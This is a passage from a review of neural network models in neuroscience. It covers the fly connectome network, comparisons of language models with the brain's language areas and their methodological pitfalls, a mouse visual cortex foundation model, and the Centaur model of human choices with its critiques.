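Neither the salamander network nor the frontal network uses the animal's actual connections. A network of the fruit fly's brain can, because electron microscopy has produced a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes a network built from the connectome of the fly's motion pathways. The network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections, and each neuron stands for one in the fly.

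The connectome doesn't show how strong a single synapse is or how fast a neuron responds. The researchers assumed that all neurons of one type share the same resting voltage and response speed, and that all synapses from one type to another have the same strength. Ten synapses from an Mi1 cell to a T4 cell therefore have twice the effect of five. The researchers used data on the chemicals the cells use to signal to determine whether each connection excites or inhibits. This left 734 numbers to find, compared with well over a million if the wiring had been unknown.

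The researchers found these numbers by training the network to estimate how each part of the scene was moving in short video clips. A small additional network computed the answer from the first network's activity at a single moment, so it could not detect motion by itself. The training used no recordings of neural activity. The researchers trained 50 copies from different starting values and compared the ten that did the task best with the results of 26 earlier studies.

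Together, the ten networks matched physiologists' findings on whether each of 32 cell types responds more strongly to increases or decreases in light. They also correctly identified T4 and T5 cells as the ones that respond to movement in a particular direction, T4 to bright edges and T5 to dark ones, and correctly showed no such selectivity in the cells that send them signals.

The network also shows how a T4 cell does this. An edge excites the cell quickly at one place and inhibits it after a delay at a neighboring place. Suppose the edge takes 50 milliseconds to travel between the two places and the inhibition arrives 50 milliseconds late. If the edge reaches the excitatory place first, excitation arrives at 0 milliseconds and inhibition at 100, so the cell responds. If it comes from the other side, both arrive at 50 milliseconds and cancel. Much of the delayed inhibition comes from Mi4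 cells. This account agrees with earlier recordings of T4 cells.

The researchers removed the training and the detailed wiring in turn to see how much the good predictions depended on each. Networks with the right wiring but random values for the 734 numbers still predicted preferences for light or dark well, but predicted preferences for direction badly. Trained networks whose wiring specified only which cell types connect predicted activity poorly. Unlike with the frontal networks, the researchers could therefore tell how much of the result came from the task and how much from the structure.

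Even together, the two constraints did not determine a single solution. In some of the 50 networks, T4c cells preferred upward movement, as they do in the fly. In others they preferred downward movement, and in a third group they had no preference. The average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so the correct group did best, but by about 0.4% over the next. In the downward group, the preferences of Mi4 and Mi9 cells for light and dark were also swapped. A researcher who recorded from T4c alone could therefore rule out the wrong networks and predict the preferences of Mi4 and Mi9.

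The fly network's variables correspond to identified cells and its connections to real synapses, so it meets both conditions of the 3M requirement by design, at least as far as the wiring goes. Silencing Mi4 therefore means silencing the Mi4 units, which gives a definite prediction for T4. In models of the visual cortex, a single neuron often corresponds to a weighted sum of network units, so it can be unclear what silencing that neuron would mean in the network. Researchers still cannot assume that training the fly network found the real strengths of the synapses or response speeds of the cells.

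Researchers tested whether knowing a network's wiring makes it easier to find its other values, using artificial networks that classify handwritten digits, in which they knew all the values. They copied only the wiring of each network and trained the rest from scratch. When the networks had 10% of the possible connections, the activity of single units in the copy correlated with that in the original at 0.85. With 80% of the connections, the correlation fell to 0.38. When the copy also had rough information about the strength of each connection, the correlation exceeded 0.9 in every case. Since brains have sparse connections, a map of the wiring should rule out many of the alternative solutions that task training leaves open.

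The model also leaves out some features of the fly's brain, including electrical synapses and the chemicals that adjust how whole circuits behave. These omissions may explain some of its errors. For example, in the networks with the best average performance, Tm4 cells became more active at a flash of light, whereas in the fly they become less active.

For T4 and T5 cells, the fly network comes closest of the three models to explaining how the animal's brain works, though most of the evidence confirming it comes from earlier experiments. Its new predictions were still untested when the paper appeared in September 2024. The most interesting is that five other cell types, including TmY3, may respond to moving bright edges. TmY3 gets no input from cells known to detect motion, so it might belong to a separate, undescribed pathway.

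Like Lappalainen and colleagues, Seung (2024) made predictions from the connectome in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, but he used no trained network. He inferred from the connections in the same part of the fly's brain that six cell types, three of them from the TmY family, probably respond to the orientation of what the fly sees. Recordings from these cells while edges move and turn in front of a fly would test both sets of predictions.

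## Language models and the brain's language areas

Nobody has a wiring diagram of the human brain's language areas, and researchers can't study another animal's instead, because no other animal has language. They have therefore compared people's brains with language models, networks trained to predict words in text. In 2021 the best of these models seemed to predict activity in the language areas about as well as any model could, and the researchers concluded that the brain's language system is built for prediction. Others have since traced much of that success to features as simple as sentence length.

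### Forty-three models and three sets of recordings

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, compared 43 models with brain recordings from people who were reading or listening. The simplest models, such as GloVe, give each word the same list of numbers (a word vector) in every sentence. A few were recurrent networks. Most were transformers, in which a word's numbers also depend on the words around it. Some transformers, such as BERT, learn to fill in a missing word from the words on both sides. The GPT models learn to predict the next word from only the earlier ones.

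The researchers used linear predictivity, fitting the weights on four fifths of the material and testing them on the rest. They divided each correlation by a noise ceiling, which they estimated from how well other people's recordings predict a given person's. GPT2-XL, a large GPT model from 2019, did best overall:

| Recordings | People | Material | Ceiling (correlation) | GPT2-XL's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
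| Brain scans, reading | 9 and 6, in two experiments | 384 and 243 sentences, in short passages | 0.32 | close to 100% |
| Electrodes on the brain's surface, reading | 5 | 52 sentences of eight words | 0.17 | close to 100% |
| Brain scans, listening | 5 | Stories of about five minutes | 0.20 | 32% |

The ceilings are low, so a score of 100% on the passages means explaining only about 10% of the variance at a typical voxel (0.32 squared), and 100% on the electrode recordings means explaining about 3%. The ceilings are probably also underestimates, because they come from differences between people, and this would inflate the models' scores.

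The argument about prediction came from comparing the models. Models that were better at predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles also had higher brain scores (a correlation of 0.44) and better predicted how long people took to read each word of a story (0.67). Skill at other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, did not correlate with brain scores. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the language system is "optimized for predictive processing" in the service of extracting meaning. The reasoning is the same as in the 2014 work on vision, but the correlation of 0.44 is weaker than those found there and explains about a fifth of the variance in the models' brain scores.

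Untrained models also did surprisingly well. With random weights, GPT2-XL averaged about 51% of the ceiling across the three sets of recordings, while random word vectors of the same size scored below 15%. The researchers suggested that the transformer's architecture is brain-like, and compared it to the structure that evolution may have given the human cortex before a child hears any language.

### Why language is harder than vision

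Researchers could compare the order of a vision network's layers with a chain of visual areas that anatomists had already mapped. No comparable map exists for language. Pascale Tremblay and Anthony Dick surveyed language neuroscientists in 2016 and found no consistent definition even of Broca's and Wernicke's areas, the two best-known language regions. Broca's area also contains both parts that process language and parts that serve memory, calculation and attention. So if a model's tenth layer predicts some region best, nobody can say whether that is the layer that should match it.

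The data are also much poorer than those for vision. A researcher can show a monkey the same picture dozens of times while recording from single sites in its cortex, and Schrimpf and colleagues put the ceiling for such IT recordings at 0.82. Studies of language usually present each sentence once. Electrodes inside the skull are available only from patients who need them for medical reasons, and the 2021 comparison used 97 electrodes from five people, 47 of them from one person. Researchers can silence an area of a monkey's brain to check a model's predictions, but they cannot do this to a healthy person's language network, so they have to rely on brain damage or on brief, mild stimulation.

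Engineers built these models to process text, and they chose next-word prediction as the training task largely because any text can serve as training data. For years they have refined the transformer by keeping the versions that predict words well. Schrimpf and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it impossible to separate the effects of the architecture from those of the task, even by training the same architecture from scratch on a different task. The ready-made models they compared also differed in size, design and training text, as well as in how well they predicted words.

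### Prediction or generally useful features

Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, accept that models that predict words well have high brain scores, but dispute the explanation. They scanned five people while each listened to about five hours of podcast stories. They then scored 97 representations, which are sets of numbers that a network assigns to words. These came from language model layers, simple word vectors, translation networks and networks that label parts of speech. Representations that were better for predicting the next word also tended to predict brain activity better. The correlation was 0.847, much higher than the one found in 2021.

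They next measured how general each representation was by reducing it to 20 numbers per word and testing how well those numbers could reproduce the other 96 representations. Generality correlated with brain scores at 0.864, as strongly as next-word prediction did. Finally, they measured how well each representation could reproduce the internal representations of a network that translates English into German. This measure correlated with brain scores at 0.780. By the reasoning used in 2021, we would have to consider that the language areas are built for translating into German, although none of the five people spoke fluent German.

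Antonello and Huth think that all three correlations have a common cause. A representation that captures many properties of words and sentences is useful for predicting the next word, translating and predicting brain activity. On this view, next-word prediction is one of several ways for a network to discover such properties, so its success is weak evidence about the brain's goal.

They also compared layers within a single model. Later layers of GPT-2 are better at predicting the next word, but brain scores peaked 60% to 80% of the way through the network and then fell sharply. The ninth of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers scored best. To see whether the last layer captured anything the ninth had missed, they fitted the recordings with each layer alone and with both together. Suppose the ninth layer alone explains 10% of the variance in a voxel, the last layer alone explains 7%, and the two together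 explain 10%. The last layer then adds nothing to the ninth, but the ninth adds 3% to the last. They found this pattern across the whole cortex.

The layer result counts against the idea that some part of the cortex represents the predicted word as the model's last layer does. It doesn't count against the broader idea that learning to predict shaped the language system, because the same training produced the ninth layer. Antonello and Huth reply that the broader idea is too vague to test until its supporters say which measurements would contradict it. They argue that brain scores would look much the same whether or not the brain worked by prediction, which the German example makes hard to deny, but they don't claim to have refuted the idea.

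### Test sentences from the same passage

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalyzed the three sets of recordings from 2021 and found a more basic problem. The original analysis had shuffled the sentences before splitting them into fitting and testing sets, so sentences from the same passage ended up in both.

When sentences from the same passage appear in both the training and test sets, a model can predict brain responses well by identifying which passage a sentence belongs to, without representing anything about its words. This is possible because recordings made close together in time resemble each other. Suppose a voxel's responses to the four sentences of one passage are 5, 6, 6 and 5, and its responses to the four sentences of another are 1, 2, 2 and 1. If the third sentence of the first passage is in the test set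 and the other seven sentences are in the training set, the average response to the three sentences from its own passage is 5.3, close to the true value of 6, while the average response to all seven is 3.1.

To measure the effect, the researchers built a model that contained no language. It only marked which moments belonged to the same passage and treated neighbouring moments as more alike. On the shuffled data, it beat GPT2-XL in both passage-reading experiments and accounted for 82% and 63% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained. On the story recordings, it explained about 100 times as much variance as GPT2-XL.

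They then repeated the analysis with whole passages held out for testing. The ranking of GPT2-XL's layers almost reversed, and the middle layers now performed best while the first and last layers performed worst. On the stories, GPT2-XL did no better than predicting the average response.

They also asked how much of GPT2-XL's remaining success simpler features could account for. They began with the number of words in each sentence and the sentence's place in its passage, then added richer features one at a time:

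| Features | Share of GPT2-XL's explained variance, first passage experiment | Second passage experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Also a fixed vector for each word | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Also which sense of a word the sentence uses | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Also the sentence's grammatical structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

For the untrained GPT2-XL, sentence length and position alone accounted for 98.4% and 100% of what the model predicted. Random weights can carry this information because the network's nonlinear function gives every word's numbers a slightly positive average. Feghhi and colleagues represented a sentence by adding up the numbers for its words. If each word contributes 0.3 on average, a sentence of eight words adds up to 2.4 and one of sixteen words to 4.8, so a weighted sum of units can recover the length. The model also adds a fixed pattern for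 each position in the text, which indicates where in the passage a sentence stands. In the electrode recordings, the position of a word in its sentence accounted for everything the untrained model predicted and for 82% of what the trained model predicted. This removes the main evidence that the transformer's architecture is brain-like.

The result for the trained model is less damaging. Word meaning is not a trivial part of language, and a model that predicts the brain because it captures word meaning has captured something real. But much simpler models capture it too. With GloVe word vectors, the three simple features still accounted for 82% and 87%. Transformers differ from these simpler models in their use of context, which contributed little here.

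In a follow-up, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains* (2025), Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues tested a wider range of models and methods. When they held out whole passages, two central results from 2021 effectively disappeared in the original recordings: GPT-style models no longer beat BERT-style ones, and models that predicted the next word better no longer had higher brain scores.

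The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase publicly reviewed the follow-up in *Open reviews* (2025). He calls it "unequivocally correct" about the mistakes but worries that readers will take it as a verdict on the whole field. Most of the studies he checked had kept neighbouring data together. The recordings from 2021 were also unusual, with few participants, isolated sentences or short passages, and a narrow selection of voxels. In larger sets of recordings from people following natural stories, brain scores do rise with next-word prediction. He cites a study of about 100 people by Charlotte Caucheteux and Jean-Rémi King, as well as Antonello and Huth's own data.

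Nastase's defence is convincing, but it isn't enough to support the conclusion about prediction. The correlation disappears in the data that first supported it. It does hold in the larger data, but there translation into German gives a correlation nearly as strong.

There is stronger evidence for the more modest claim that language models predict activity in the language areas better than chance. According to *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, the match remains when researchers reduce the number of dimensions in the models, and it appears only for models trained on human language. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that transformers predicted the brain activity of people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. But the layers' scores did not follow surprisal,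 a measure of how unexpected each word is, though they should if prediction were the main reason for the match.

Jia (2026) applied much stricter tests in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* and found no match. A model had to beat deliberately scrambled versions of itself, reproduce the pattern of similarities between brains, and pass two further tests. None of the 146 cases passed, although signals known to be present did pass the checks designed for them. This is weak evidence against the other studies, because only 35 of the 414 comparisons in the first test showed even a positive correlation with the recordings, and scores that low would be unlikely to pass any control.

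### How a model that has never heard speech predicts the auditory cortex

When people listen to speech, language models trained only on written text predict activity in their auditory cortex, which tracks the sounds of speech. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, explains that words with more letters tend to have more sounds. The model represents the number of letters and the auditory cortex responds to the number of sounds, so the model scores well for the wrong reason. The same can happen with photographs, where object size is correlated with background blur.

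Toneva's group tested this explanation by finding where a text model represents word length and disrupting it. Toneva said the model's ability to predict the auditory cortex then "immediately vanished". An earlier study from the group, *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics* (2023), used a different method and found a smaller effect. Removing information about the number of letters cut the scores in early auditory areas by more than 30%, so letter count left much of the score unexplained. The larger effect would be more convincing if the model could still predict the auditory cortex after the researchers disrupted some other feature just as much. Another test would use words whose letter and sound counts differ. "Through" has seven letters but only three sounds, so a model that relies on spelling should predict the wrong response to it.

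Toneva points out that researchers caught the mistake only because the auditory cortex is already fairly well understood. Much less is known about the areas that handle meaning, so a similar coincidence there could go unnoticed.

She concludes that we should treat a language model as a model organism rather than a finished model of the brain. Biologists use this term for species such as the mouse and the fruit fly, which they study in depth partly to learn about other species. A traditional model starts from a hypothesis, such as Hodgkin and Huxley's that separate currents of ions cross a neuron's membrane. A language model already works when researchers begin to study it, but nobody designed the mechanisms inside it. Researchers first have to discover what it computes, by locating its representations and disrupting them, and only then ask which of those computations the brain shares.

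The proposal to treat language models as model organisms, which echoes McCloskey's comparison of networks with a biologist's flies, describes the work well and discourages treating a model's score as an explanation. But it doesn't explain why findings about the model should apply to people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) notes that philosophers ask the same question about real organisms, and for mice part of the answer is that they and we inherited much of our biology from common ancestors. Language models share no ancestors with us, but they learn from text that people wrote. That is a reason to expect them to pick up the same regularities of language as people, but not to expect them to process language in the same way.

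Toneva's remedy, which she calls brain-tuning, is to make the model more like the brain by training it further on brain recordings of people listening to stories. She reports that the tuned models predict brain activity better for new people and new stories, and that the order of their layers matches the order of processing in the brain more closely.

### Models trained to fit the brain badly

Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, trained language models to fit brain activity badly. They began with small versions of three models (BERT, GPT-2 and Llama) and two sets of brain scans, one of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and one of six people reading stories from a radio programme.

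The researchers attached two extra parts to each model. One continued to predict words, which kept the model's ordinary ability intact. The other learned to predict the brain scans from the model's activity. Normally, training would adjust the whole network to improve this prediction. The researchers instead used gradient reversal, which flips the sign of the adjustments to the model itself. The added part still learned to predict the scans, while the model's activity became less and less useful for predicting them.

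This kind of training might damage a model whatever the target. The researchers therefore trained a second set of models in the same way, but with the scans in a scrambled order so that the scans no longer matched the text. They compared the two sets on more than 200 tests of linguistic knowledge, such as whether a verb agrees with its subject or whether the subject of a sentence is alive. They included only pairs in which the model from the first set fitted the brain significantly worse than the model from the second, and the two predicted words about equally well.

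The models that fitted the brain badly lost significantly more often. The effect was clear for BERT and Llama, borderline for GPT-2 trained with the *Harry Potter* scans (p = 0.055), and inconsistent for GPT-2 trained with the radio stories, where the training had removed less of the fit. Models trained to fit the brain better outperformed the scrambled controls in every case but did not always outperform the original models. Merlin and Toneva conclude that fitting the brain is necessary for a model to keep its linguistic competence.

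That conclusion goes beyond what the experiment shows. Suppose a voxel responds more strongly to words about living things. Training the model so that nobody can use it to predict that voxel has to blur the model's distinction between living and lifeless things, and the model will then do worse when asked whether a subject is alive. The loss of information causes both the poor fit and the poor test result. In Woodward's terms, the training was not an intervention on the fit alone, and it is hard to see how any training could be.

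The scrambled control doesn't address this, because training with scrambled scans doesn't target any particular information for removal. A closer control would remove the same amount of linguistic information, but select it without using brain data. For example, researchers could train a model to be useless for predicting the internal representations of Antonello and Huth's German translation network. If that damaged the model just as much, the brain recordings would only have been one way of picking out generally useful features.

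The information that predicted these scans overlaps with information about grammar and meaning, so the scores probably reflect more than sentence length and position. A model's fit to the brain can also fall while its word prediction stays about the same, at least on the text of the experiment. This makes it harder to explain the fit by the model's skill at prediction.

The tests also don't show whether a model uses the information they detect. For each test, the researchers trained a small classifier on the model's activity, which shows only whether the activity contains that information. The models still predicted words as well as before, so they may not have needed the information they lost.

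### Language models as evidence of what is possible

We can learn about human language from these models without relying on brain scores. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, by Haruto Suzuki and Saku Sugawara, treats them as modal models, which provide information about what is possible or necessary and need not describe how things are. Schelling's checkerboard model, for example, weakened the belief that segregated neighbourhoods must result from strong prejudice, without showing how any real city became segregated.

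The best-known claim of this kind in linguistics is the poverty of the stimulus argument, associated with Noam Chomsky, which holds that children hear too little language to learn its grammar without innate knowledge specific to language. A network that had no such knowledge but learned the grammar from the same experience would be a counterexample, however little its internal workings resembled a brain's. Suzuki and Sugawara add that the scenario has to be credible to people who know the field. We would learn little about children from a network that needed a thousand lifetimes of text to learn grammar.

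By this standard the evidence is mixed. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by about age 13, and ordinary language models train on thousands of times more. In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition begun in 2023, researchers trained models on no more than 100 million words, and the best came close to much larger models on tests of grammar. However, many of these models went through the same text hundreds or thousands of times. Researchers disagree about how well language models handle rare constructions, and some report that the models learn patterns found in no human language as easily as real ones, or more easily. If so, the models cannot help explain why human languages have the form they do.

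Suzuki and Sugawara criticise both extremes in the debate. They argue that some linguists dismiss language models because the models do not work as people do, and so overlook what the models can show about how language could be learned. Others, such as Steven Piantadosi, think that the models' success refutes Chomsky's approach and that the models can replace traditional theories. Suzuki and Sugawara argue that this second group mistakes a demonstration that language could be learned in a certain way for evidence that people learn it that way.

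On their view, language models would have to satisfy Cao and Yamins's 3M++ to count as how-actually explanations, and they fall short on both of its conditions. The first is that a model should produce the same behaviour as people, but language models underestimate how much readers slow down at sentences that mislead them at first, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell". The second is that the model should map onto the brain, but because there is no agreed sequence of language areas, nobody can yet say what a successful mapping between a model's layers and the brain would look like.

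They place models on a continuum from how-possibly to how-actually explanations, with the BabyLM models closer to the how-actually end than ordinary ones. This is less helpful, because a model can improve in one respect and not in another. A model trained on a child's share of words is better evidence about what children could learn, but its layers may correspond to the brain no better than an ordinary model's do. In 2021, GPT2-XL had high brain scores but was trained on far more text than any child hears.

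Anyone making the argument from possibility also has to specify what the network started with. Transformers have no built-in grammar, but their designers spent years selecting architectures that learn language well. A defender of innate knowledge could say that this selection played part of the role that evolution played in humans. To answer this objection, researchers would have to show that the same architecture learns other things, such as images or music, about as readily, so that whatever helps it learn grammar is not specific to language.

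## Models trained directly on neural recordings and human choices

The language models in these comparisons learned from text, and researchers looked for a match with the brain afterwards. A data-trained network, such as the one fitted to the salamander's retina, learns from the neural recordings or human choices it is meant to explain, so a good match on its training data is expected. The more interesting questions are how far the match extends beyond that data, and what researchers can do with the network if it does. In 2025 *Nature* published two unusually large data-trained models, one of the mouse's visual cortex and one of the choices people make in psychology experiments. Both are foundation models, meaning networks that are trained on a large and varied body of data and can then be adapted to narrower uses.

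### A network fitted to the mouse's visual cortex

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 awake mice that watched videos while standing or running on a treadmill. Their network has four parts. The first estimates what the mouse sees, given where its eye is pointing. The second takes in the mouse's running speed and pupil size, because both vary with activity in visual cortex. The third, the core, does most of the computation, applying layers of filters to the video and then a recurrent stage. The last, the readout, has separate weights for each recorded neuron and predicts its activity from a weighted sum of the core's outputs at one place in the image.

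The researchers trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. They then froze it and fitted only the other three parts to each of four new mice, using 4 to 76 minutes of video per mouse. For comparison, they trained networks of the same design from scratch on one mouse at a time. They scored both kinds of network by the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, as a share of the noise ceiling. Networks with the shared core needed less than 30 minutes of recordings to pass 0.65 for the typical neuron in every mouse, while those trained on one mouse needed more than an hour.

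The researchers trained the networks only on natural videos, so they also tested them on photographs, drifting patches of stripes, flashing dots, moving noise and clouds of moving dots. The shared core helped with these too. With the core, the networks needed 16 minutes of natural video to pass a score of 0.55 on the drifting stripes, compared with more than an hour without it. Testing on new kinds of stimuli is better than the usual test on more stimuli of the same kind. But a score of 0.65 means that the model explains about 42% of the variance it could explain, and 0.55 means about 30%, so the models still miss much of what these neurons do.

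Wang and colleagues present the model chiefly as a way to run experiments in a computer. To show that this works, they measured the preferred orientation of about 30,000 neurons, first by showing moving noise to three mice and then by showing the same noise to the model. The two measurements typically differed by 4° for the 11% of neurons with the strongest preferences, and by 7° when a looser threshold included 43% of the neurons. They conclude that researchers can measure such preferences in the model and use their time with the animal for something else.

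Other experiments are impossible in the animal. In the MICrONS project, researchers recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one mouse, then cut up a cubic millimetre of its visual cortex to map the cells and their synapses with an electron microscope, so they could not show that mouse any more videos. Wang and colleagues used the shared core to fit a model to the short recordings made beforehand, and they write that it allows "essentially unlimited scans" after the tissue is gone.

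They also used the model to relate neurons' function to their anatomy. They call the 512 weights in each neuron's readout its functional barcode. From the barcode alone, a simple classifier identified which of four visual areas a neuron was in 68% of the time (chance is 25%) and which of 11 cell types, defined by shape and position, it belonged to 32% of the time (chance is 9%). In a companion study, the barcodes helped predict which neurons have synapses with one another, even after accounting for the distance between their branches.

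All the neurons in this model are outputs, however, so none of them affects any other. Suppose that in the mouse one neuron strongly excites a second. Silencing the first neuron in the mouse makes the second less active, but setting the first neuron's activity to zero in the model leaves the prediction for the second unchanged, because that prediction comes from the core. The fly network built from a connectome does predict the effect of silencing a neuron. Wang and colleagues' model can predict how a mouse's neurons respond to a new video, but not how they respond when some of them are silenced.

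### A language model trained on ten million choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, wanted one model that could predict behaviour in any psychology experiment that researchers can describe in words. They wrote out 160 experiments as text, including each participant's complete session. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people. To build their model, Centaur, they kept the weights of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B fixed and trained a small set of added weights (0.15% as many as the original) to predict each person's next choice.

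One of the experiments is the two-step task, which psychologists use to measure how far people plan ahead. A player chooses one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to its own planet but sometimes to the other's, and then looks for treasure. If an unusual flight leads to treasure, a player who just repeats rewarded choices takes the same ship again, while a player who thinks about the routes takes the other ship, which usually goes to the planet with the treasure.

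Centaur gives each option in a choice a probability. A model's score is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the option the person chose. Lower scores are better, and giving each of two options a probability of 50% scores 0.69. On people left out of the training, Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and the models psychologists had designed for the particular tasks 0.56. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 64%, 56% and 57% for the chosen option. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

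Centaur also did well on experiments outside its training data. When magic carpets replaced the spaceships in the two-step task, it scored 0.51 and the specialised model 0.61 (lower is better). In a gambling game with three options, it scored 0.42 and the specialised model 0.98, though the training data had only included games with two options or more than three. Binz and colleagues also had Centaur play the two-step task by feeding its own choices back to it. The simulated players, like real ones, included planners, repeaters and mixtures of the two.

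Centaur's developers write that the next step is to translate the model into a theory. In the meantime, they suggest using it to plan studies, for example to find out which design gives the largest effect or how many participants a study needs. They also show how it can help researchers find a simple model.

Binz and colleagues chose a study in which people saw four experts' positive or negative ratings of two products and picked one product. They asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices in words. One of its suggestions was that people choose the product with more positive ratings and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert. The researchers turned this into a formula and measured how badly it fitted the choices, adding a penalty for each adjustable number. The formula scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5, so the formula missed a good deal of regularity in people's choices.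 They then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula did not. In all of these, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings but the approval of a more reliable expert.

They therefore replaced the strict order of the two rules with a weighted average. Suppose the most reliable of four experts approves only of product A, and the two least reliable approve only of product B. Counting approvals gives 1 for A and 2 for B, so the strict version always favours B. The reliability rule weights the experts 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, which gives A 1 and B 0.375. If someone's choices depend 30% on counting and 70% on reliability, A scores 1 and B about 0.86, so the person slightly prefers A. The averaged version scored 71.7, as good as Centaur, and is easy to follow.

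This is the best argument for Centaur as an aid to explanation. The short formula is the explanation, and Centaur showed the researchers how much was left to explain and where to look. The formula still needs testing on new people, because the researchers revised it after examining some of the choices they scored it on.

### Altered instructions and impossible memories

Some psychologists were impressed by Centaur. Russ Poldrack, who co-wrote *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, said that it does all these tasks "in a way that's just like a human subject", according to *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*, a 2025 New York Times report.

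Jeffrey Bowers, who led the 2023 critique of vision networks, called Centaur "absurd". The *Science* news story *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* reports that his group found Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven, and that they could prompt it to give reaction times of one millisecond. In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Bowers and colleagues argue that Binz's team had not tested the model severely, and that it lacks the most basic limits of the human mind. They add that psychologists would have learned little even if it passed such tests, because their main aim is to develop theories that explain behaviour.

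*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) contrasts Centaur with general models of the mind, such as Soar and ACT-R, which specify how memory and learning work and so rule some things out. Under any serious theory of this kind, memories of events do not become easier to retrieve as time passes, and people do not remember long lists of words better than short ones. But a language model trained on the choices of imaginary people who did remember long lists better would presumably learn to predict those choices too. Orr and colleagues conclude that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour "sans cognition", though they welcome Psych-101 as a resource.

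Binz and colleagues could cite a test in which Centaur predicted the choices of human players in economic games 64% of the time, but those of artificial players with matched statistics only 35% of the time. This shows that training made Centaur specific to people, but does not answer Orr and colleagues' objection that the specificity comes entirely from the data and that nothing in the model accounts for it.

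Other critics tested whether Centaur relies on the description of the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, removed crucial information from the instructions, and Centaur still did much better than the specialised models. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, used the four tasks that Centaur predicted best. In separate tests, they deleted the instructions, deleted everything except the sequence of choices, and replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J.

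If Centaur had followed the last instruction, its predictions should have stopped resembling people's choices. Instead it beat the specialised models on all four tasks, as it did with no instructions. Given only the sequence of choices, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues, such as whether a person tends to repeat the previous answer.

A simple calculation shows how far such a cue can go. Suppose people press the same key as last time on 80% of trials. A model that gives this option a probability of 0.8 every time scores

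−(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) = 0.50

This is better than the specialised models' average of 0.56 across the experiments, and the model contains no information about the task. The specialised models also used one set of parameters for everyone, while Centaur could pick up a person's habits from the earlier choices in its input, so beating them may be an easier test than it sounds.

Even so, Centaur's failure to follow the instruction to answer J is weaker evidence than Liu and Ding suggest. Centaur is meant to predict a person's choices, and its input showed that the person sometimes pressed other keys, so it was sensible to ignore the instruction when predicting the next choice. Centaur also did significantly better with the original instructions than with any of the altered versions, so it does use them. Liu and Ding accept this and say their results do not rule out the general approach.

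Hughes reports in *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* that Live Science asked Binz and colleagues about these findings but had received no response when the article was published. The tests on new tasks in their *Nature* paper partly answer the findings, because a model that had only memorised its training data would fail them. But those tests do not rule out habits that are common to many tasks, and they do not address the digits.

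Binz and colleagues also reported that training on choices made Centaur's activity better at predicting brain scans of people playing the two-step task. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, repeated the comparison with other language models that were not trained on people's choices and could only consult a description of the task. These models fit the choices almost as well as Centaur, in some cases with no significant difference, and predicted the brain scans about as well. Because models with different training can reach similar scores, the scores are poor evidence that Centaur solves the task as people do.

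### Epicycles and black boxes

Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, discuss both foundation models and warn that neuroscientists may replace one black box, the brain, with another of comparable complexity. Pavlick put it more bluntly in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience, Brown researchers say*: "You can't explain one black box with another black box." Taken literally, this is too strong, since a model can describe the right mechanism before anyone understands it. But until someone understands Wang and colleagues' model, we can't tell from its predictions whether it describes the right mechanism, and it can't help anyone reason about the cortex.

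Serre and Pavlick think that researchers should use such models to make predictions and then interpret how the models work. In their example, researchers can make a language model produce "bad" when given "good" by adding a certain list of numbers to its activity, and "bueno" by adding a different list. The same additions work on other words, so the model seems to represent relations such as "opposite of" as directions in its activity. Researchers could then record people's brain activity to test whether the patterns for opposites differ in a similarly consistent way. This hypothesis would be worth testing even if it proved false of people. Toneva similarly thinks that language models can serve as model organisms.

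In an April 2026 essay for The Transmitter, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador compares the new models to the epicycles of Ptolemy's astronomy, the circles upon circles that predicted the planets' positions for over a thousand years. He says Newton's theory was barely more accurate, but its single law also covered falling apples and the tides. Zador thinks understanding is this kind of compression, because a person can keep a short theory in their head and work out its consequences there. His example from neuroscience is Hodgkin and Huxley's four-variable model of the nerve impulse.

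Zador's main evidence comes from an experiment by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who trained a transformer on tens of millions of simulated orbits. It predicted the planets' future positions very accurately. When the researchers trained it further to report the force on each planet, the answers implied a different law of gravitation for each subset of the data. The network had apparently learned many local rules that worked for the solar systems it was trained on but that, as Zador says, nobody could use to send a rocket to the moon.

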